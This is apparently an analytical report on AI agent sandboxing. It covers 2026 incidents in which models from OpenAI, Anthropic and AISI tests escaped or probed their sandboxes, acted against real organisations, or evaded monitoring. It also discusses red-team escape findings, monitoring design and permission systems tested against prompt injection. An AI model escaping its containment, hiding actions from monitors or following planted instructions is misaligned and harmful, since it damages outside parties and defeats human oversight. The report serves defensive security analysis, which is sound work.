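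Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes and, in those that had used its sandbox tools, found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had used misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox. This supports what Anthropic wrote in May, although the overlooked January incident shows that such searches can miss incidents.

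### Internet access that the testers had granted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its agents worked in virtual machines that isolated them from the institute's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. No agent escaped its virtual machine, but this is weak evidence that the machines are secure, because AISI found that no agent had tried to escape.

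Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without network sandboxing. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it stopped the runs within an hour. It now requires a justification for each grant of internet access. It is also adding network limits to these tests, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test.

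### The breach of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a model got around this restriction on 20 September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that looks up website addresses.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, which had nothing to do with hacking. When its search tool didn't help, the model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this quickly, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

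The incident seems to have done little harm, but it is a bad sign for isolation. OpenAI had spent two months hardening its research systems and had adopted the rule that no single compromise should open a way out, yet one wrong setting was enough to open one. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also limited DNS lookups to approved ones, added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

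### The most common causes

The incidents had four kinds of cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Irregular's test environment (four incidents with Claude and one with an OpenAI model); OpenAI's September breach |
| Flaw in a connected service | OpenAI's package service |
| Failure of the isolation layer | The containers in OpenAI's July incident, though the agents reached the internet another way |
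| Access granted on purpose | AISI's tests |

Misconfiguration was the main cause in six of the eight incidents. But five of the six happened in one company's test environments, so the count overstates how often separate organisations make such errors. Some cases also had more than one cause. For instance, OpenAI's shared credentials let its agents set up the first message board in May, before they exploited any flaw in the package service.

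The eight incidents are probably a small part of the total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The table also can't show how strong the isolation layer is, because an agent that finds an open connection doesn't need to attack a hypervisor. If builders fixed every misconfiguration, agents that still tried to get out would have to attack the remaining barriers, and the isolation layer might fail more often. Testing how well those barriers hold requires attacking them deliberately.

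### What OpenAI's own agents found

During its September pause, OpenAI directed teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, to look for weaknesses in isolated copies of its research systems. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the effort used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

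After the July incident, OpenAI cut most outbound connections from its training environment but kept some for logging, performance measurements and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", which let them reach the internet in limited ways, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents escaped from virtual machines and communicated through shared hardware. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and contributed security patches to open-source projects including the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

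These results make Anthropic's statement from May less reassuring. Its report that hypervisors had held meant only that nothing had yet broken them in Anthropic's products. By October, models were escaping from microVMs, one of the stronger kinds of sandbox. A patch to gVisor doesn't prove that an agent escaped from it, but it suggests that even mature isolation software contains flaws that a capable model can find.

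Some of the results are encouraging for isolation, however. According to OpenAI, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. They also had advantages that a model in training wouldn't normally have, including instructions to attack and access to code and configuration details. And OpenAI could fix the flaws they found before it resumed training.

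A pilot review earlier in 2026 gives some reason for caution about the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the fixes.

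### Fewer connections or more layers

Removing connected services helps, but how much depends on how likely an agent is to find a usable flaw in each one. Suppose this probability is *q* for every service and the flaws are independent. With *n* services, the chance that at least one gives the agent a way out follows the same formula as for repeated attacks:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 10%, an agent with ten services to attack gets out 65% of the time, and an agent with three gets out 27% of the time. But OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost every service, so *q* may be closer to 90% when a strong model searches thoroughly. An agent would then get out 99.9% of the time with three services to attack, and 90% of the time with only one.

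If each service has a second barrier behind it that fails independently 10% of the time, the chance of getting out through that service drops from 90% to 9%. The total risk is then about 25% with three services and 61% with ten, so reducing the number of services is useful again.

Real barriers are rarely fully independent. If two barriers run on the same kernel or take their rules from the same configuration file, one error there can disable both. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations use overlapping, independent controls and prepare for attacks on those controls.

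### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's agents still need to learn to search and browse, so the company has built what it calls an offline world from web pages it has collected and indexed. Agents can use browsers, coding tools and other software there without accessing live websites, and they can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

OpenAI aims to contain agents within a boundary that withstands "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. OpenAI hasn't completely disconnected the agents' environment, because it needs some connections to run and monitor its experiments.

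Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos would go further. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, he says that a test like the one in July should be run in an environment that is "completely air-gapped away from the internet", meaning that it has no network connection to the outside. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says OpenAI may have been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations.

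If Shea-Blymyer is right, more careful testing might have been enough. The September breach is evidence for Pilling's position, because it happened after OpenAI had become much more careful. But an air gap would make the agents harder to supervise from outside, and OpenAI caught that breach through its monitoring. An air gap would also be impractical for most agents at work, since they have to use live services.

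Anthropic has similarly disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. It has also disclosed that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. EdexLive reports that this prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Neither company now relies on hypervisors alone to keep its most capable models off the internet.

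OpenAI plans to keep training offline until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. It hasn't said what improvements would be enough.

### What carries over to other companies

Most companies use AI agents under much safer conditions than those in these tests. The models in the July cases ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking and had instructions to break into systems. Some of OpenAI's agents could also reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

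Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company's ticket-sorting agent has much less reason to look for a way out.

Anthropic found that its usual safeguards would also have helped, with the hacking classifiers in Claude Fable 5 blocking all three of its main incidents and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode blocking two. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

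But agents can also start looking for a way out during ordinary tasks. The September breach began with a question about a blog post. The first recorded attempt to get out through OpenAI's package service, on 8 May, came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open some links. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access weren't working, and problems like broken links and expired logins are common in any company.

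OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model, which wasn't taking a hacking test either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives such models more chances to do something unwanted.

The weak points in the infrastructure are ordinary too. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that many companies run code behind an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, such as on the machines that build and test their software. GitLab sells software-development tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound. Claude Cowork's leak had already shown that an allowlist entry lets an agent use everything an address offers. OpenAI's July incident showed that an agent that can take over the service at that address can reach whatever the service can reach.

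The online shop has a similar weak point. Its sandboxes download packages from a private registry, much as OpenAI's agents did. Because the registry allows only downloads, agents can't leave files for each other there. The shop can make it safer still in two ways:

- Each sandbox should get its own login, which expires when the task ends.
- The registry itself should have no internet connection. A separate program, which no agent can reach, can fetch new packages and copy them in.

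The harness deletes each sandbox after use but not the staging shop, so a file that one agent leaves there could influence the next. Restoring the staging shop to a clean state after every task can prevent this.

A check before each run would catch errors like the one at Irregular. Before giving the agent a task, the harness can try to connect from the new sandbox to a few addresses that should be blocked. If any connection succeeds, the harness should not start the agent. The check won't reveal an unknown flaw in the registry, but it requires no hacking skill and takes only a moment.

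The shop can't afford to search its systems with hundreds of billions of tokens. It can still benefit from other people's searches by installing security updates promptly, but this isn't always enough. OpenAI's agents discovered that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so a company with every available update would still have been vulnerable.

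### Evidence that would settle the question

The most informative test would be to repeat OpenAI's red-teaming on the same system after the fixes. If an equally thorough second search found very few new flaws, and stronger models didn't find many more, developers could probably make isolation reliable by searching and patching. But if each new model found as many escapes as the last, patching would not make a sandbox safe enough to rely on alone. OpenAI now runs such tests continuously, so it should be able to publish the trend.

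The results would need more detail than OpenAI has released, such as how much computing each escape took, what information the agents had, and which barriers would still have stopped them. Testers should also report failed attempts, since a few escapes in ten serious attempts would suggest much weaker isolation than a few in thousands. Outside evaluators would also have to check the fixes, which METR and Redwood Research had not done in October. Escape benchmarks can help compare models, but they test sample sandboxes rather than a company's own mix of services and settings.

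Evidence from ordinary work is also missing. The known incidents come mostly from hacking tests or training, and nobody has published a reliable rate of such incidents for agents that customers use with normal safeguards. Companies could report every attempt to cross a boundary, including failed ones, along with the number of tasks and the cause. If ordinary agents almost never try to cross a boundary, correct settings and timely updates may be enough for a business like the shop. If they try often, as OpenAI's models did when their tools stopped working, the shop will need a second barrier even around an agent that only fixes its checkout.

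## How much useful work do the limits cost?

A second barrier costs money, and it may also stop the agent from doing something the shop wanted done. Builders disagree about how much useful work is lost. Some think every restriction makes an agent less useful. Others think firm limits let an agent do more, because its owner has to approve fewer of its actions.

### The case for fewer restrictions

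Werner (2026), in *You're starving your agent*, argues that Claude Code outdid earlier agents because it could use a developer's whole computer, including every service the developer had logged in to. Werner asked an agent to calculate the distances from a home address to nearby schools and shops and put them on a flyer. The agent installed a mapping library, called a government service and produced a PDF. When Werner told it the flyer was ugly, it installed a different library and made a better flyer.

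Werner hadn't foreseen any of these needs, and he doubts that anyone can predict what an agent will need for a job. Companies don't try to predict this for their staff either, and they give a new employee a full laptop even if the first task is to edit a web page's styling. Werner accepts that a more powerful agent can do more damage, but he compares a heavily restricted one to an intern, who can't break the live system and isn't very useful. His company, Freestyle, provides computers for agents, so it gains if builders agree with him.

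People without that interest have made similar observations. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, accepts the trade-off, saying in *State of the Claw* that the abilities that make any agent valuable also let it leak data. Willison found that Claude Code without approval prompts felt like a "completely different product", because it could work through hard problems while he did something else.

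### The case for firm limits

Microsoft also wants an agent that works alone, but blames approval prompts for preventing it, because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system. Microsoft therefore put the controls outside the agent's reach and lets it act freely inside its microVM. An incident or a failed deployment can now start an investigation with nobody watching. The gain so far is mostly in investigating, because under Microsoft's production rule every change still goes to a person.

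Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, a company loses more by not using them. It also argues that limiting the damage an agent could do can make it reasonable to use a capable agent that would otherwise be too risky.

The evidence for this view is mostly about interruptions. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and *Agent Sandboxing*, a post by the makers of the code editor Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures how much more work the agents finished.

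*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, argues more generally that stronger guarantees increase what an owner can safely delegate, as long as no action can bypass the checks. This is correct but incomplete, because the limits that make an owner willing to delegate more tasks also reduce what the agent can do. A company that would never let an unconfined agent near its servers gains from a sandbox, while a developer who already gives an agent full access, and has had no accident yet, mostly notices what stops working.

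The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Werner advises choosing the restrictions first and then giving the agent everything they allow, which is roughly what Microsoft did. They would still disagree about network access. In Microsoft's design, Werner's agent could have installed both libraries if the package registry was on the approved list, but it couldn't have called the government service, because nobody would have thought to list it.

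### Tasks that become impossible

The most obvious loss is work the agent can no longer do at all. In claude.ai, for example, the agent can't keep a workspace between sessions. By default, the code editor Zed blocks its agent's terminal from writing outside the project, writing to the folder where git keeps its records, or making network requests. The agent can still edit code and run tests, but it can't save a version in git or download a missing library.

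Software can also fail inside a sandbox for technical reasons. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that some build tools depend on fine details of how Linux handles system calls, which gVisor's substitute kernel may not reproduce.

The online shop's agent sees orders without names or addresses. Suppose checkout fails for every customer with an apostrophe in their surname. The agent can see which orders failed but not what they have in common, so an engineer with access to the names has to find the fault. The shop might accept this, since such faults are rare and a leak of its customer list would be serious. It should still count the engineer's hours as a drawback of the limit.

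### Legitimate calls refused

Other tasks remain possible under the limits but fail because a rule wrongly blocks one of the steps. *AgentCap* (2026) tests a system that allows a value in a tool call only if trusted information supports it. Without any attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with the newer GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the losses were 11.7 and 5.9 points. The newer model lost more on one benchmark and less on the other, so better models don't reliably remove these losses.

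The same test included Progent, which had caused almost no drop in task completion in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. This time, agents completed 68% of tasks with Progent, 78% with AgentCap and about 81% with neither. The model that wrote Progent's rules often permitted only the values it expected, so the checker refused legitimate calls with other values. Developers of a rival system ran this comparison, but the gap of about 13 points shows how much the work lost to a system can depend on who writes its rules and for which tasks.

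Some refusals happen because two safeguards have inconsistent rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a design that at first seemed to refuse 11 of 54 legitimate tasks. Five of these were errors in the test, which had treated commands that only read files as if they wrote to them. The other six occurred because a policy check allowed writing to the computer's temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's own folder. A builder could reduce such refusals by making the two safeguards agree on where the agent may write, without weakening either one.

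The six refusals amount to 11.1%, although with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Claude Opus 5, relying on its own judgment, failed to carry out only one of 30 legitimate requests. But it let through 53 of 59 attempts to get round the rules, while the new design let through nine of 117. The two sets of cases differed, so the comparison is rough.

A low refusal rate per call can still affect many tasks. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If a task needs 100 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is:

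1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 33%

Most of those tasks should still succeed, because the agent learns the reason and can try another approach. But this takes extra time, which a count of finished tasks doesn't include.

Published figures can also hide friction by counting restricted tools as allowed. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that vets tools before an agent may use them and can accept a tool with restrictions. In one test, the system accepted six harmless tools with restrictions, and the scoring counted these as correct decisions, although someone using the tools would have run into the restrictions.

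### Start-up time and memory

Isolation adds little delay compared with the time the model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run in gVisor. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer, which hardly affected the agents' response times but would matter more for a job that reads files all day.

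*Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, reports start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. AWS's figure for a default machine is under 125 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for a task that lasts several minutes, but large if the builder starts a new machine for every command. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond start-up would take four times as long as the program itself. *Sandlock* instead aims to start a process sandbox in under 10 milliseconds, but that sandbox shares the host's kernel.

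A full virtual machine has to boot an operating system, which usually takes at least several seconds. Claude Cowork runs its virtual machine on the user's own computer, so the user has to wait for it to boot and has less memory for other programs while it runs.

On a server with many agents, memory can be a tighter limit than time. Firecracker needs only about 5 MB per virtual machine, but the programs inside need far more. *TideSand* (2026) measured agents' sandboxes and found that they use the processor in short bursts but keep their memory between bursts, while the model generates its next response. If each sandbox needs 4 GB, a server with 256 GB can hold at most 64 of them, even if most are idle.

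*TideSand* compares several systems that try to recover this memory. AgentZip compresses a sandbox's memory while the model is working and starts restoring it before the next command needs it. DeepSeek's DSec allots its sandboxes more memory in total than the server has, on the assumption that they won't all need it at once. These methods save memory, but a sandbox may stall if its memory isn't restored in time.

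Checks on tool calls add further delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds if it considers the task, the source of each value and the chain of delegation. At 100 milliseconds per check, a task with 200 calls takes 20 seconds longer. If the model also takes 0.5 to 3 seconds to respond for each call, the task would take between 100 seconds and 10 minutes without the checks, so they lengthen it by 3–20%.

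### Engineering work

OpenAI lost more work to rebuilding its systems. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers had to examine each kind of work separately before it could resume. On 18 August 2026, many training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said that its new safety requirements slow model releases.

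Few companies train such models, so Microsoft's experience is closer to what other builders can expect. Microsoft redesigned Azure SRE Agent after a year in production, and it still finds gaps in the new controls. But it didn't have to rewrite the agent's tools, because they work with the credential proxy as they are.

The shop would avoid most of this work by buying sandboxes and a proxy from a supplier. It would still have to write the refund rule, decide which columns to leave out of the replica, and revise both whenever the business changes.

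### Computing spent on monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. The monitoring covers training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of its Astra model with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson described this as an internal research cost, so it isn't added to customers' bills.

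The cost would be higher if OpenAI examined everything equally closely. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes how cheap classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads whatever they flag, together with a random 5% of what they passed. If the classifiers flagged 10% of activity, the reviewer would read 14.5% of it:

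10% + 5% × 90% = 14.5%

Only cases that still look suspicious go to an investigating agent, which can reconstruct what happened and run code to check the evidence. OpenAI's largest training runs and its staff's use of Codex skip the cheap first stage, so the reviewer reads all of that activity. This is probably one reason the cost varies so much between kinds of work.

If the shop paid $2,000 a month for its agent's model, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add $400. A simpler agent with narrow permissions may cost less to monitor, because ordinary software can detect some problems, such as a sudden rise in refunds, at almost no cost.

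### What security staff can no longer see

Isolation can also keep a company from seeing what an agent does, as happened with Claude Cowork. Endpoint security software on an employee's computer can normally stop a program that behaves like an attack, but Cowork runs inside a virtual machine, which looks like a single program from outside.

Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards, but these only partly solve the problem. A security team that reads about a leak an hour later can't stop it. The logs may not reveal the leak either. If an agent follows planted instructions and sends data through a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorized request. The team also depends on Cowork to record its own activity, whereas endpoint software observes programs independently.

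Installing the security software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but an agent that gained control of the machine could switch the software off. Recording activity at the sandbox's boundary is safer. The shop's harness logs every tool call and its proxy logs every connection, and both are out of the agent's reach. Staff can then watch live what enters and leaves the sandbox, but they can't see everything that happens inside it.

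Some companies' security rules require them to monitor every computer. If they can't make an exception for the virtual machine, they can't use the product, and they lose all of the agent's work instead of a few percent.

### A monthly calculation

The lost work matters only in comparison with the damage the limits prevent. In an example with invented figures, an agent does 10,000 tasks a month, each worth $20, and fails badly once in every 5,000. The limits don't change how often it fails, but they reduce the cost of each failure from $500,000 to $5,000. They also reduce the value of the agent's work by 10%.

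| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Average number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the failures | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Monthly result | Loss of $800,000 | Gain of $170,000 |

To match the gain of $170,000, the unlimited agent could cause at most $30,000 in damage a month, the equivalent of 0.06 failures. It would have to fail about 33 times less often, or once in roughly 167,000 tasks.

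A better model would make the limited agent safer too. If *v* is the value of a task, *c* the share of the benefit lost, *p* the failure rate, and *L* and *l* the costs of a failure without and with limits, the limits are worth having when:

*c* × *v* < *p* × (*L* − *l*)

Here the limits cost $2 per task and save $99. If both agents used the better model, the limits would still save more than they cost unless failures became about 50 times rarer.

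The calculation leaves out the cost of building and running the limits. If they cost more than $170,000 a month, the owner would be better off with no agent. For a small business whose agent does $2,000 worth of work a month, the same engineering could easily cost more than the work is worth.

### Where the calculation misleads

Two failures a month is an average, so if failures occur independently, about one month in seven has none. In such a month the unlimited agent earns $200,000, while the limited one earns at most $180,000. At the break-even rate of 0.06 failures a month, the unlimited agent looks better in 94% of months but loses $500,000 about once every 17 months. A manager who judges by recent results would probably remove the limits. A business that can't survive a $500,000 loss should keep them even if both agents earn the same on average.

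Attacks aren't random, so the failure rate in ordinary work is a poor guide to how often they succeed. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, one prompt succeeded 24 times out of 25. If an attacker found a text that worked as well on this agent and sent it 100 times, about 96 attempts would succeed. At $5,000 each, they would cost the owner $480,000 despite the limits, so the owner needs a cap on total damage as well as on each failure. The same applies when accidents happen in clusters. Multiplying the loss per attack by 96 may also overstate the total loss without limits, since a deleted database can't be deleted again.

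The $5,000 figure assumes that the limits hold and that the agent acts alone. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that permissions that look harmless individually can combine across agents. For example, an agent with no access to payroll data may be able to approve another agent's request for it. An estimate of the cost of a failure therefore has to account for what the agents could do together.

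The lost 10% may also be worth more than an average 10% of the agent's work. Limits tend to block unusual tasks, and some of those are urgent. If the agent sorts every ticket correctly but can't repair the checkout on the busiest night of the year, the shop may lose far more than a tenth of the agent's value. The limits would prevent some failures altogether, but they might cause others. OpenAI found that its models were more likely to probe their surroundings when the tools they expected didn't work.

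### What a fair test would measure

Most published tests don't report the numbers needed for such a calculation. Surapani and colleagues write that studies "almost always" omit how often a system refuses legitimate actions. Without that figure, a system that blocks everything looks perfect. They want tests to measure security and usefulness on the same realistic tasks, including legitimate tasks that resemble attacks, and to let attackers adapt to the defence. In one of their scenarios, the system has to let a sub-agent write a report to the right folder, then block its attempt to write outside that folder.

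Testers should report refusals both per tool call and per task. *Parallax* (2026) notes that wrongful refusals can't occur while an agent is only chatting, so a test that includes a lot of conversation will show a lower overall rate. That rate will be too low for someone whose agent mostly calls tools.

The burden on users includes the time they spend answering prompts, writing rules and correcting them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant approvals and a reviewing model that gave them little insight or control. A test should also run long enough to show how many people switch the limits off, because a safeguard that many users disable protects less in practice than in the laboratory. *Parallax* warns that users will disable the limits if the system blocks too much legitimate work, as happened with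 overly aggressive antivirus software.

Testers should report the longest delays as well as the average, and include the time the agent spends waiting for a person. If most checks take 10 milliseconds but one in a hundred takes a minute, the average is about 0.6 seconds, which is far from both.

A company also needs to know whether the limits fit its existing access systems. The large cloud providers already check each request against the permissions of the agent's account, but Surapani and colleagues note that those checks don't cover which person or task the request serves. A test could count how many accounts and services a company has to change to add this information. It should also check that the parts work together. In another scenario from Surapani and colleagues, a user gives an agent access to a database for an hour but withdraws it after 45 minutes. Requests before the withdrawal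 have to succeed, and a request at minute 50 has to fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential.

Someone who didn't see the run could test the audit records by trying to reconstruct it from the logs alone, including who asked for each action, what permission allowed it and which text influenced it. Many companies would struggle with this. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

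The shop can run a small version of such a test itself, using 500 old tickets and alerts whose right outcomes it knows. It can replace the customers' details with invented ones and give the tasks to the agent in the staging shop, first with all the limits in place and then with one limit removed at a time. If removing a limit lets the agent finish 40 more tasks, the shop can look at those tasks and decide whether to loosen the limit, write an exception or keep giving that work to a person.

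## Who sets the limits, and how are they kept in force?

When the shop's test shows that a limit blocks useful work, the employee who gives the agent a task could decide whether to loosen it. So could an administrator who writes rules for the whole company, or software that works out permissions from the task. Even a well-chosen rule has no effect if the agent's software never applies it, which has happened in several widely used products.

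### Users, administrators and software

The user knows best what a task is for, so *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as the final authority on permissions. But users often can't tell what a permission allows, and the choices they get are crude. Before an agent pays Bob $100, a bank typically asks the user to let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user must either agree or give up the task. People who build their own agents have more control, but *MiniScope* notes that they often grant too much access because it is easier than configuring each app correctly.

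Anthropic prefers administrators to set the boundary for agents whose users can't judge technical requests. In Claude Cowork, a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share with the agent. This lets one expert protect hundreds of people, but that expert can't foresee everything they will need. GitLab, for example, at first stopped its agents from using most of the computer's temporary folder. Models routinely put scratch files there, and according to GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, the block led to fragile workarounds such as copying repositories into the project folder. GitLab now allows writes to the temporary folder.

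An administrator's rule also has to be broad enough to allow every legitimate task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a $500 limit on payments. If a user tells the agent to pay $100, the limit still lets it pay $499.

Software can set new limits for each task, but requests are often incomplete, and an attacker's text may influence the result. Some designers limit that influence by setting permissions early. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that predicts a coding agent's permissions before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) similarly plans from the user's objective and a fixed list of tools. As with the dual-model pattern, this does not block an instruction that the user pastes into the request.

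### MiniScope's smallest set of permissions

Many online services let users connect other apps through OAuth, a standard that gives an app limited access without the user's password. The service groups its functions into permissions called scopes, such as one for reading a calendar and another for changing it. MiniScope takes the list of functions in each scope from the service's public documentation.

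The agent starts with no permissions. For each task it submits a plan of its calls, and MiniScope searches for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

minimize Σ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ, so that at least one chosen scope covers each call

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of functions it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total. Suppose a plan needs functions A and B. The narrowest scope with A allows five functions and the narrowest with B allows six, for a total of 11. A third scope allows only nine functions, including both A and B. Google Calendar offers more than one scope for 24 of its 37 functions, so there is often a choice.

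MiniScope then prompts the user for any missing permissions, which the user can grant once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against what the user granted.

In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the agent gets read-only access to find it. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete emails. The user wanted only a reply and can refuse. But the attacker has still influenced the request, because MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for whatever plan the agent submits. It also can't stop an attack that needs no new permissions, such as sending an email to the wrong person once the agent has permission to send emails.

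Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared it with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Commercial models chose the best set of permissions in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

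The "best" set in this test is the one that scores lowest on MiniScope's own measure, which counts functions. By that measure, a scope with one destructive function looks narrower than a scope with ten harmless ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set. A company can replace the scores with its own, but then somebody has to judge how dangerous each scope is.

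### PAuth's check on amounts and recipients

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, derives the exact calls a task requires, including their amounts and recipients. In their main example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user reviews and signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it.
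2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi card of the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
3. Citi gives the agent the balance, $1,200, in a signed record that also states where the number came from.
4. Chase checks the signature and the condition, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. It accepts a payment of $300 to the card and asks the user about anything else.

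Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, it can't pay more than $300 or pay a different recipient without the user's consent. The banks' models receive the task but no outside data, so text planted on a website can't reach them.

The test used 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Sharma and colleagues also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and let all 100 tasks run without further questions. Its success in stopping the calls follows largely from its design, which rejects a payment of $301 when the task requires exactly $300.

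The second result depended on careful wording, because Sharma and colleagues had rewritten tasks to add missing details. One original task asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new rent. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a question for the user.

The agent can fill such gaps itself and show the user a revised task with the additions highlighted. But it may take an address from a file that an attacker has edited, and the user then has to notice that the address is wrong. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every task carefully, which the evidence on approval fatigue makes doubtful. Reviewing one task is still easier than reviewing every call, and 26 of the tasks needed at least five calls.

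PAuth also needs the services to take part. Each one has to run a language model and sees the whole text of the task. A company can put a proxy in front of a service that hasn't adopted PAuth, but the proxy then holds the credentials, and security depends on the proxy.

### AgenTRIM's risk labels

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step. Before the agent goes into service, AgenTRIM lists the agent's tools from the source code and runs the agent with test requests to see what each tool does. It replaces the tools' descriptions with its own. By default, it labels tools that change something as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk.

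During a task, AgenTRIM checks the calls the agent proposes. If all of them are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed, and a second model must approve each call. If they are mixed, the high-risk calls must wait for a later step. The approving model receives only a summary of the task's progress, so the agent's reasoning can't sway its decision. However, the summary draws on tool results, which may contain an attacker's text.

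AgenTRIM reduced the share of successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3% on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Without attacks, it raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 71.1% to 77.1%. The progress summaries probably explain much of this gain, because unprotected agents often repeated the same call, and task completion fell markedly when Betser and colleagues removed the summaries. The agent took about 1.8 times as long with AgenTRIM as without it and cost twice as much.

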